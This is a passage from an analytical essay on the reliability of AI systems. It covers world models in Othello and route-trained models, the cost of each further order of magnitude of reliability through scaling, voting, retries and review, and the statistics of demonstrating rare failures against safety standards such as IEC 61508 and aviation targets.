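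*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) puts the Othello models from Li and colleagues through a harder test. It replaces some of a model's chosen moves with other legal moves and lets the model continue. A model trained on artificially generated games still played almost perfectly by the rules, but one trained on championship games failed immediately. This may be because experts reach only a narrow range of positions, so their games do little to teach a model which moves are legal elsewhere.

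In the same paper, researchers tested models trained on routes through a city. Two routes that end at the same junction leave a driver with the same choices, so a model with a coherent map should treat them alike. A model trained on random routes scored 100% on this test when the researchers compared only the next turn, but 50% when they also compared longer continuations. It had learned which turns were possible at each junction but had not combined the junctions into one consistent map.

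Good predictions can therefore coexist with a poor model of the situation, as the second premise requires. Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, predicted the positions of the planets fairly well even though it put the Earth in the wrong place. The detour test supports the third premise, since the weakness appeared when a game left its usual course. But the other Othello model passed, and it had also learned from sequences alone. A model trained to predict text may or may not develop a good world model, depending in large part on its training data. But these were small models in closed worlds, so we can't infer from them how good a leading system's world model is.

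### When reliability implies a world model

Richens and colleagues prove that any agent, whatever its design or training, must have learned a model of its environment if it reliably achieves many different goals.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability P, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a series of subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such series. The number of subgoals in the longest series is the goal's depth, n. The agent's failure rate, δ, is relative to the best possible agent. If that agent achieves a goal half the time, an agent with a δ of 10% must achieve it at least 45% of the time.

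The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a box with an unknown probability. The robot may press a left button and then succeed in at most 70 of its next 100 attempts, or press a right button and then succeed in more than 70. A competent robot will press the button for the likelier outcome, so its choice reveals whether it is acting as if the probability were above or below about 0.7. Repeating this with other numbers narrows the estimate. The error in the estimate is at most

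√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an agent with a δ of 10%, this gives:

| Depth of goals | Largest error when P is 0.5 | Largest error when P is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.015 |
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.0047 |
| 10,001 | 0.0075 | 0.0005 |

An agent that can handle longer goals must have a more accurate world model, but even a good general agent may know very little about rare events, such as the collapse of an old mine. At a goal depth of 101, the possible error for a one-in-a-thousand event is almost five times the event's probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and be unprepared for it.

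The theorem supports the critics' third premise but weakens their conclusion. If it applies, an agent needs a world model to be highly reliable across varied, multi-step goals, so a language-model agent that became this reliable must have learned one. Critics can't rule this out just because the agent learned from text. They would have to show that training on text can't produce a good enough model, and the Othello results offer evidence on both sides.

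The theorem covers only some kinds of reliability. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at single-step goals without learning the probabilities. A system with one narrow job may not need a world model either. A sound verifier can also ensure that the answers a system accepts are correct, even if the generator has no world model.

Real environments also violate the assumptions, because they change over time and agents see only part of them. Real agents fail completely at some goals, and in those cases the bound guarantees nothing. The researchers tested agents that failed this way in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. They could still estimate the probabilities from the agents' choices with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

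Language models usually choose their outputs partly at random, which the original theorem doesn't allow. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below 50%, although the resulting estimates are less accurate. The extension also covers agents that can't see the whole state, but only if their goals refer to the true state of the world. If success depends only on what the agent observes, the agent may not need to know the state that produced those observations. For example, an agent whose goal is to reach a screen that reads "Your flight has been booked" could succeed without knowing whether the reservation exists.

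Even where the theorem holds, it shows only that the agent's behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct a world model, not that the agent uses such a model to plan.

### Grounding the whole system

A generator trained on text can also be part of a grounded system. The insurer's software can look up the customer's policy, request a photograph of the damage and check the proposed payment against the policy limit.

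In Majumdar's theory, if the software adds context C to the input, the ceiling rises by I(C;Y|X) / H(Y), which can't exceed the resolvable gap. In the burst-pipe example, adding the right policy raises the ceiling from 0 to 1. Xu and colleagues point out that their theorem no longer applies in this case, because the system now gets information about the truth from outside its training examples.

The system then depends on the quality of its sources. Suppose half of customers are covered, but the policy database gives the wrong answer for 2% of all customers. If the chatbot has no other information, it can't be right more than 98% of the time, and it has only about 0.86 of the 1 bit of information needed to be certain whether a customer is covered. Reaching 99.9% accuracy would require better records or a second source, which would help much less if it copied from the first.

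Adding documents can lower a model's success rate even when the ceiling stays the same or rises. In Majumdar's theory, extra context can never lower the ceiling, because a perfect reader could ignore whatever was irrelevant. Mohsin and colleagues warn that real models are not perfect readers. Searches return badly ranked or loosely related passages, which take up limited space in the prompt, and the model may not connect the right passage to its answer.

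Checks during the work can stop an early error from spoiling what follows. Majumdar expects them to work best when a mistake shows up close to where it occurs, as a missing bracket does in a program. For the same reason, structured outputs such as forms with fixed fields should be easier to check. Checks are much less useful for a poem, because the effect of a line may depend on lines the model hasn't written yet.

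Coveney and Succi are pessimistic about language models but see promise in this kind of design. They suggest letting the model propose the next step and having other components evaluate the proposal, so that the model's tendency to invent things becomes a source of ideas. Their example is AlphaEvolve, in which a language model writes variations of a program and an evolutionary algorithm selects and refines them.

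Frequent observation can also reduce the need for prediction. Richens and colleagues cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that the world is its own best model. An agent that checks the airline's database after each booking needn't predict whether the booking went through. But checking afterwards is too late if the action is irreversible, so the system first needs an accurate prediction of the result from the model itself, a simulator, a test environment or a person.

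## What each further gain in reliability costs

Every method of making mistakes rarer takes time or money, whether it is a larger model, a second opinion or a check before an irreversible action. A convenient way to compare methods is by the time or money needed to add one more nine of reliability, which means cutting failures tenfold. Each additional nine takes about as much as the last with some methods, but ten times or ten billion times as much with others.

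### The ten-billion-fold estimate

The largest figure comes from the scaling laws of pretraining. Developers measure a model's prediction error by its loss, which is the average of −ln q over the tokens of a text the model hasn't seen, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Loss falls roughly as a power law as models grow. If the exponent is α, using m times the resources multiplies the loss by m^−α, so cutting the loss to a tenth takes 10^(1/α) times the resources.

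Coveney and Succi compare this with Monte Carlo simulation, in which scientists estimate a quantity by random sampling:

| Method | Exponent | Effect of doubling the resources | Resources for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo simulation | 0.5 | 29% less error | 100 times |
| Language model, generous estimate | 0.1 | 6.7% less loss | 10 billion times |
| Language model, computation only | 0.05 | 3.4% less loss | 10²⁰ times |

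The exponents for language models, from a 2020 OpenAI study, are 0.075 for the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 0.095 for training data and 0.05 for computation. Coveney and Succi round these up to 0.1 and still conclude that scaling can't make language models reliable enough for science with any reasonable amount of resources.

Their arithmetic for what it takes to lower loss is right, but to apply it to wrong answers, they treat loss as if it were an error rate, which they admit is not entirely correct. A slightly wrong prediction of the next word often does no harm, especially in intermediate reasoning that the model can revise. They also leave reasoning models out of the argument.

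### Why loss is not an error rate

Some loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no model can reliably predict whether a writer will choose "big" or "large". Majumdar's scaling law therefore includes a fixed minimum loss, plus a part that shrinks with more data or a larger model, depending on which is limiting performance.

Ignoring the floor makes the avoidable part of the loss look harder to remove than it is. Suppose a model's loss is 0.76, the floor is 0.6, and total loss is falling with an exponent of 0.05. The avoidable part is 0.16, so its exponent is 0.05 × 0.76 / 0.16, or about 0.24. If that exponent held, cutting the avoidable part tenfold would take about 16,000 times the resources, rather than 10²⁰ times. That is still a lot, and nobody knows where the real floor is.

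Total loss can also hide continuing progress. In *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025) split loss into three components and found across 32 models that only one follows a power law. That component makes up a smaller share of the loss in larger models, which would explain why total loss falls more slowly than expected at very large sizes.

Loss also averages over every token, but most tokens don't decide whether an answer is right. Suppose a 1,000-token answer depends on one choice between two options. If the model's probability for the right option rises from 0.45 to 0.55, greedy decoding goes from always wrong to always right. The loss on that token falls from 0.80 to 0.60, but the answer's average loss falls by only 0.0002.

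Coveney and Succi expect the difference between loss and error to vanish when a model must give exact answers to scientific and mathematical questions. This is roughly true at a token with only one right continuation. If the model gives that continuation probability q, its chance of sampling a wrong one is 1 − q, which almost equals the loss, −ln q, when q is close to 1. Making that token ten times as reliable therefore means cutting its loss tenfold. But the exponents in the table describe an average over all kinds of text, and loss on the tokens that determine whether an answer is correct may fall much faster than the average.

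Competition mathematics is a good test because the answers are exact. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports scores of 94% for GPT-5.1 and 100% for GPT-5.2. Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark*, an independent test, gives GPT-5.2 99.0%. Even with the lower score, the error rate fell sixfold, from 6% to 1%. If error rates fell with resources at an exponent of 0.1, that drop would have taken 60 million times the resources, yet OpenAI released the two models about a month apart. The problems had been public for months, which may have raised the scores, and 30 problems are too few to tell 99% from 99.9%.

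The same upgrade improved accuracy on everyday facts much less. OpenAI reports that it cut the share of ChatGPT answers with an error from 8.8% to 6.1% when the model could search the web, but only from 12.7% to 12.0% when it couldn't. Other models graded the answers, so these figures are approximate.

### Gains that loss does not record

Much of the recent improvement came after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

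| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 relied on size instead. Coveney and Succi use it as an example of diminishing returns because it cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o, without a substantial gain in mathematics or science. The table partly supports them, since GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored below both reasoning models. Their argument is stronger against ever larger pretraining runs than against language models in general.

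Loss is a poor guide to what it takes to add another nine of reliability on a particular task. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss tracks capability when the pretraining data stays the same. But *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that task performance followed a clean linear trend in only 39% of cases, and that small changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

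OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, gives the company's own loss figures, measured on a fixed sample of its code. Loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could converse fluently, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. From the first of these models to the last, loss fell by less than a quarter. If the losses are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose only from 37% to 47%. By the power law with an exponent of 0.05, that reduction in loss takes about 200 times as much computation.

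Loss has also begun to fall faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate from the same data that it fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This is consistent with the power law, which relates loss to resources, not time. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing. A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, but thezvi doubts this.

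Coveney and Succi's calculation omits better training methods, which can lower loss without a matching rise in computation. OpenAI expects progress on loss to slow again near the floor, but it also expects each small reduction there to bring a larger gain in ability.

### One more nine from voting

Voting is far cheaper if errors are independent. When a vote ends once one answer leads by k, the error rate is about ((1 − p)/p)^k. Each extra nine therefore needs a lead larger by ln 10 / ln(p/(1 − p)), and each unit of lead takes 1/(2p − 1) votes on average:

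| Success rate of one vote | Extra lead per nine | Extra votes per nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.3 |
| 0.6 | 5.7 | 28 |
| 0.51 | 58 | 2,900 |

A real lead must be a whole number of votes, so these figures are averages over several nines. At p = 0.9, the ninth nine takes no more votes than the third. But the number of votes per nine depends heavily on p, and a model that is right only slightly more often than it is wrong needs thousands for each one.

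Cutting failures by a given factor takes a constant number of extra votes only until systematic errors dominate. Suppose p is 0.9 on almost every question, but on 100 questions in a million the model's most common answer is wrong. Requiring a lead of three votes leaves about 1,470 failures per million, a lead of four about 250, a lead of five 117 and a lead of six 102. Going from five to six takes as many extra votes as going from three to four, but it prevents 15 failures per million instead of more than 1,200.

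### Paying for longer reasoning

Longer reasoning can correct some errors that voting would repeat, but there is no comparable formula for its cost. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that capabilities began to improve faster when developers increased computation per answer, reinforcement learning and reasoning tokens within the same few months, so the effect of longer reasoning alone is hard to isolate. Progress did not accelerate on one test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools.

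OpenAI sells GPT-5.2 Pro for difficult questions where a better answer is worth the wait. It costs 12 times as much per token as the standard GPT-5.2. These error rates follow from the published scores:

| Benchmark | Errors, GPT-5.2 Thinking | Errors, GPT-5.2 Pro | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.6% | 6.8% | 11% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) | 13.8% | 9.5% | 31% |
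| BrowseComp (web research) | 34.2% | 22.1% | 35% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 65.5% | 63.4% | 3% |

None of these reductions comes close to adding a nine of reliability. The difference on GPQA Diamond is only one or two of its 198 questions. The price per answer may differ by more or less than a factor of 12, because the two versions may use different numbers of tokens.

Gains also flatten at larger budgets. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which AI agents could spend up to $10,000 per run trying to speed up the training of a small language model. The best agents, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, sped it up by about 1% and 1.5%. People had spent roughly $2,500 for each 1%, though that estimate is very uncertain. METR calculated that agents gave better value than people only up to a budget of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. The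 test measured training speed rather than reliability, but it shows that extra spending can stop helping long before the budget is used up.

### Retrying whole tasks

If something can recognise success, an agent can repeat a failed task until it succeeds, which takes 1/p attempts on average. Since p falls as tasks get longer, the number of attempts rises. For an agent with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, the two curves that Ord considered give:

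| Task length in human working time | Attempts, constant hazard rate | Attempts, Weibull with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 16 hours | 2 | 2 |
| 32 hours | 4 | 2.9 |
| 64 hours | 16 | 4.9 |
| 160 hours | 1,024 | 16 |

Each attempt is also longer. If the cost of an attempt is proportional to task length, a 160-hour task costs about 5,100 times as much as a 16-hour one under a constant hazard rate, and 79 times as much under the Weibull curve.

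Splitting the task into parts avoids most of this work. Suppose the 160-hour task has ten 16-hour parts, and a check after each one shows whether it succeeded. The agent needs two attempts per part on average, or 320 hours of work in total. Repeating the whole task until it succeeds would take about 164,000 hours under a constant hazard rate and 2,500 under the Weibull curve.

Estimating retries from an average success rate gives too low a number when some tasks are harder than others. If a model succeeds 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, its average success rate is 50%, which would imply two attempts per task. It actually needs 5.6 attempts on average, because the hard tasks take ten each. Retries don't help at all on tasks that the model never solves, and GPT-5 failed every attempt on a third of the tasks near its horizon.

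For tasks that the model can solve, a sound verifier lets an agent add another nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, with only a few more attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Each further nine therefore raises the limit on attempts by one when p is 0.9 and by about 3.3 when p is 0.5. The agent rarely uses the extra attempts, so they add little to the average number of attempts per task.

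Training and retries can work together. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) describes the chance of at least one success in k attempts by the formula

−ln(pass@k) = E₀ + C₀ / C^α

Here C is the computation used in pretraining, and the other quantities depend on k. E₀ is a floor that more pretraining doesn't lower. It falls roughly exponentially as k rises and is practically zero at about 100 attempts. So on the benchmarks tested, more pretraining alone eventually stopped improving results for a single attempt but kept improving them for a hundred. Users benefit from those hundred attempts only if a checker can pick out a correct one.

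### Specifications, reviewers and repairs

A checker's main cost is usually labour. HeadTopics reported that one program checked Alpöge's 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in just over three minutes, but people had to write the formal statement and confirm its meaning. Such work is done only once. If a specification takes 200 hours of specialist work, that is 12 minutes per case over 1,000 cases and less than a second per case over a million.

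Human review takes time on every case. Suppose a model gets ten of 1,000 insurance claims wrong, and a reviewer spends five minutes on each claim and catches 90% of the errors. The reviewer works 83 hours and catches nine errors, or about one every nine hours. A second reviewer who catches 90% of the remaining errors also works 83 hours but finds, on average, less than one. Each review cuts the error rate by 90% in the same 83 hours, but the second takes ten times as long per error caught, about 93 hours.

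Reviewers share blind spots, just as models do. If 2% of errors would fool every reviewer, as a convincing forged invoice might, no amount of review can cut errors more than fiftyfold. Retries also add to reviewers' work. If an agent succeeds once in four attempts and each attempt takes two hours to review, each accepted result takes eight hours of review on average.

Developers can also find the causes of failures and fix them one by one. Suppose the share of failures due to the nth most common cause is proportional to 1/n². Fixing the six most common causes removes about 90% of failures, but removing 99% takes about 60 fixes and removing 99.9% about 600. Each tenfold cut in failures then takes about ten times as much work as the one before, even if every fix takes equal effort. Later fixes probably take more, because rare causes are harder to find.

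### Cheap nines and unaffordable nines

| Route | Cost of each further nine | What stops it | Worked figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining | 10^(1/α) times the resources, if errors followed loss | The floor, and facts missing from the data | 10 billion times at α = 0.1 |
| Voting | A fixed number of extra votes | Systematic errors | 1.3 votes at p = 0.9 |
| Longer reasoning | No general formula, but returns often flatten | Missing information and mistakes the model doesn't notice | 3–35% fewer errors at 12 times the token price |
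| Retries with a sound verifier | A fixed number of extra attempts | Tasks the model never solves | At most 3.3 more attempts at p = 0.5 |
| Formal specification | One-off labour, then cheap checks | Requirements that nobody can formalise | 200 hours, or 12 minutes per case over 1,000 cases |
| Human review | One more reviewer for every case | Errors that every reviewer misses | 83 hours per 1,000 claims |
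| Fixing causes one by one | Ten times as many fixes, if shares fall as 1/n² | Causes that nobody has found | 6, then 60, then 600 fixes |

The cost of each additional nine depends on the kind of error being removed, so people who call nines cheap and people who call them unaffordable can both be right if they have different errors in mind. A model that misreads one figure in ten at random can gain several nines from a handful of votes. If it also misunderstands a hundred unusual policy clauses, each in its own way, votes won't help, and someone has to find and fix each one separately. A single product usually has both kinds of error, so its first few nines may cost almost nothing and the next one a great deal. A developer who extrapolates from the early nines will then badly underestimate the budget.

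Developers can sometimes make a model's output more reliable without the most expensive fix. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has trouble with 35 × 43. A larger model might fix this at great cost, but a calculator does so for almost nothing.

Falling token prices lower these costs without changing how they grow. A preview of o3 solved 87% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 90.5% at about 1/390 of the cost, but the error rate had fallen only from 13% to 9.5%. With an exponent of 0.1, making computation a thousand times cheaper would let a developer halve the loss for the same money.

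When an agent retries failed tasks, a large fall in price also produces a much smaller gain in the length of task it can finish. For the agent with a 16-hour horizon, a thousandfold fall in price would extend the longest task it could finish on a given budget from 16 hours to about 128 under a constant hazard rate, or about 360 under the Weibull curve. An eightfold longer horizon would also reduce the 128-hour task to two attempts.

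A model with a higher price per token can cost less per result. GPT-5.2 cost 40% more per token than GPT-5.1, but OpenAI found that it cost less to reach a given quality on several agent tests because it needed fewer tokens. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* reports that running ten benchmarks cost $1,294 with GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting and $1,498 with Claude Opus 4.5, which scored slightly lower.

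The amount of human labour falls only if models take over some of the work, as Claude Code did when it wrote much of a verified compression library. If people still have to read every claim, the reviewer would still need 83 hours even if tokens were free.

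## Showing that failures are rare enough

A developer who has built a very reliable system still has to convince regulators, insurers or customers that it is reliable, which can be harder than building it. If a system fails once in a billion hours, nobody can observe it long enough to confirm that rate.

### The rule of three

The simplest evidence that failures are rare is a long run of trials without one. Suppose each trial fails independently with probability p. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np) when p is small. This chance drops to 5% when np reaches −ln 0.05, or about 3. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

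By this rule, showing that a system fails less than once in 100,000 trials takes 300,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the number of trials needed rises to about 474,000. Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. For 99% confidence, the multiplier of 3 becomes 4.6.

A system must be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on average once in 100,000 trials gets through 300,000 without a failure only 5% of the time, and one that is ten times better does so 74% of the time. A system has to be nearly 60 times better to have a 95% chance of passing.

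Measuring a failure rate takes more trials than setting an upper limit on it. For a failure rate p measured over n trials, the standard error is about √(p/n), so n must be about p divided by the square of the standard error the tester will accept. Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes 10 million trials, which would produce about 100 failures. Importance sampling can reduce the number of trials, but only if failures cluster on inputs that the tester can find.

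### What safety standards require

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. The limits for systems that act on demand come from a manual by Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial equipment. The hourly limits and the amounts of testing come from *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015).

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Clean demands for 95% confidence | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours for 95% confidence |
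|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1 in 10 | 30 | Under 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 2 | Under 1 in 100 | 300 | Under 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 3 | Under 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Under 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| 4 | Under 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | Under 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

The limits per demand apply to systems that are needed at most once a year, such as emergency shutdown systems, while the hourly limits apply to systems that act more often or run continuously. A level 4 shutdown system needed once a year would fail less than once in 10,000 years. A chatbot that received a million requests a day and failed on one in 10,000 would fail 100 times a day.

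Aviation's figure of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours applies separately to each catastrophic failure condition, rather than to the aircraft as a whole, according to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance for aircraft makers. A catastrophic failure condition is a kind of system failure that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. The figure goes back to Concorde in the 1960s. British officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one in 10 million hours. They divided that rate equally among an assumed 100 catastrophic conditions, which gave each a limit of one in a billion hours.

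Less serious failures have looser limits, such as one in 10 million hours for those that could kill a small number of passengers. The worst failures must not only be rare enough but also meet a general rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely it is. An aircraft would break this rule if one wrong answer from a language model could bring it down, even if the model were almost never wrong.

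### Why testing alone falls short

In 1993, two pairs of researchers explained why testing could not establish such low failure rates for software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A program that just met this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Seeing that failure in testing would take about 1.14 million years with one copy of the program, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

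Programmers can record how the failure rate falls as they fix bugs and extrapolate the trend, but this doesn't help enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

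Voting among separately written programs seems more promising. If three programs run once a second and each fails independently once in a million runs, a majority vote fails about once in 90 million hours. But the programs Knight and Leveson tested did not fail independently, and at failure rates this low, nobody can check whether other programs do. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would calculate a failure rate for the vote that was more than 300 times too low.

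Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe. For someone with no prior opinion about a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program must run for a billion hours without failure before it has even odds of running another billion. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of a billion more failure-free hours is about one in a million. To be confident after a short test, an observer needs strong reasons to trust the program beforehand.

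Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, their million-year test shrinks to 1.3 years. Many jobs for language models are closer to this exception than to flight control, because developers can run thousands of short tasks at once. At one cent per run, 300,000 runs would cost $3,000. But if a person spent five minutes grading each answer, grading would take 25,000 hours.

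Conventional software has a similar problem. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper and noted that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible. Confidence then depends on whether the simulation and the program that judges the results are trustworthy. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed limit on how much dependability anyone can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

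### What engineers add to testing

Airliners fly with software that testing cannot show to fail less than once in a billion hours. Britain's regulator certified the Airbus A320, but *Design for Validation* quotes the regulator's head of avionics admitting that it could not fully verify the plane's software. Where exhaustive testing is impossible, the FAA accepts evidence that manufacturers specified, built and checked a system by approved methods, which are stricter for functions whose failure would be more dangerous.

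Littlewood and Strigini objected that good methods don't establish a particular failure rate. If a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the eleventh will succeed is 11/12, far below the confidence an aircraft needs. They discussed several other sources of trust, which apply to language models to very different degrees.

Simple designs and small changes are safeguards that hardly apply to language models. An engineer can keep a shutdown system small enough to understand completely, and can change only one part at a time. A language model has billions of parameters, and further training can change its behaviour on inputs unrelated to the new training data.

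Formal proof can be used for only some parts of a language-model system. It can verify the model's output, as with proofs checked in Lean, or the ordinary software around the model. But a proof applies only to a formal description, and Littlewood and Strigini warned that the description may not match the real world.

Independent protection is more useful. Under guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry, engineers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. If they needed a lower risk, they had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. A company can likewise put a separate guard between a language model and any dangerous action.

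Suppose a model proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 tasks, and the guard misses one in 10,000 of those actions. A dangerous action then gets through once in 10 million tasks. Showing this by testing the whole system would take 30 million tasks without a failure. Testing the two parts separately would take about as many. Testing the model takes only 3,000 trials, but testing the guard takes 30,000 dangerous actions that the model really proposed, and collecting those would take 30 million tasks. Invented examples take less work to produce, but the guard may catch them more easily. A fixed rule, such as a limit on payments, avoids the problem because engineers can prove that it blocks every payment above the limit.

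A clean service history may be worth little as evidence, even for popular language models, whose enormous numbers of requests make it look like the best source. Ladkin and Littlewood explain that relying on such a record requires that somebody noticed every failure and that future inputs have exactly the same distribution as past ones. They describe a program with a maintenance mode that a certain combination of inputs switches on. That combination never appears in the old records but occasionally appears in a new customer's data, and the program then stops doing its job.

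They also limit the method to deterministic programs that carry nothing over from one run to the next. The rule of three can still hold for programs that use sampling, because trials with fresh random numbers can be independent. But memory can make trials dependent. If an agent saves a wrong note and relies on it in its next 500 tasks, those tasks aren't independent trials.

### Mistakes in the test itself

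METR publishes time horizons at 50% and 80% success but not at 99%. It explains that an accurate 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and that they would have to be very short. Very short tasks are harder to design, and the time humans take on them is harder to measure. The result would also be much more sensitive to broken tasks and to METR's choice of method, including the curve it fits.

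A few broken tasks can make a 99% horizon impossible to measure. If a bug makes two in every hundred tasks impossible, even a perfect agent can't score above 98%, however short the tasks are.

METR's existing suite is also too small for this purpose. If an agent passed six runs of each of the suite's 228 tasks, or 1,368 runs in total, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about 0.2%. But repeated runs of the same task usually end the same way, so the runs are equivalent to closer to 228 independent trials, which would put the failure rate below only about 1.3%.

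Wrong reference answers cause the same trouble in question-and-answer tests. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which leading models, including OpenAI's o1, failed about 0.1% of the school arithmetic problems in the GSM8K benchmark after researchers corrected its answer key. If 0.5% of the reference answers were wrong, a model that actually failed 0.1% of the problems would appear to fail about 0.6%.

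Having people check every recorded failure removes false alarms but doesn't reveal wrong answers that the grader accepted. If the grader catches a share d of the real failures, n clean trials put the failure rate below 3/(dn), not 3/n. With a grader that misses half of all failures, showing a rate below one in 100,000 takes 600,000 clean trials. To calculate this, the developer has to know what share of failures the grader misses.

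### When evidence goes out of date

All this evidence applies to one version of a system and one set of users. Pan and colleagues treat it as expired once the model, the documents it searches or the tools it uses change. A company whose system handles 5,000 cases a day would need 60 days to collect 300,000 cases. If it replaced the model every two months, it would retire each version just as it had collected enough evidence about it.

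A developer can use results from an earlier version to decide what to test in a new one, and can rerun the old test cases. But the new version may fail on cases that the old one handled well. Littlewood and Strigini likewise pointed out that a bug fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the program. The only way they saw to gain high confidence in a fix was to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure.

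A change in what users ask can affect the failure rate as much as a change of model. Suppose a model fails on one in a million ordinary requests and one in 100 unusual requests. If one request in 100,000 is unusual, the overall failure rate is about 1.1 in a million. If unusual requests become a hundred times more common, the same model's failure rate rises to about 11 in a million.

### A comparison with driverless cars

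Waymo's driverless cars have a large service record, and their failures are easier to notice than a language model's wrong sentence. By Waymo's own analysis, reported in Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), the cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. This comparison is possible because human drivers have injury crashes often enough to provide a clear baseline.

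The same record is much weaker evidence about very rare events. If a type of accident had never happened in 270 million miles, the rule of three would show only that it happens less than once in 90 million miles. At an average of 25 miles an hour, 270 million miles is about 11 million hours of driving. Demonstrating the aviation figure would take more than 250 times as many hours.

A closed construction zone, which is a rare case, led to a halt in the cars' freeway service in November 2026, according to the same report. A count of injury crashes gives little warning of such problems. If one car misjudges an unusual road closure, others running the same software may make the same mistake, so miles driven by such a fleet are less independent than miles driven by different people.

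## What this means for high-stakes automation

Whether a system should work unsupervised depends on how often it fails, how much damage a failure does, how much effort a check takes and how many failures the check would catch.

### When human review pays

Paying a person to review a system's output makes sense when

error rate × loss per error × share of errors caught > price of a review

Suppose an insurer loses $50,000 each time its model wrongly approves a claim. Each review costs $20, and reviewers catch 70% of the errors. Since 20 / (50,000 × 0.7) is 1/1,750, review saves money if the model makes more than one error in 1,750 claims. A review prevents an average of $350 in losses if the model makes one error in 100 claims, but only $3.50 if it makes one in 10,000.

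| Loss per error | Share of errors caught | Review pays above an error rate of |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 70% | 1 in 35 |
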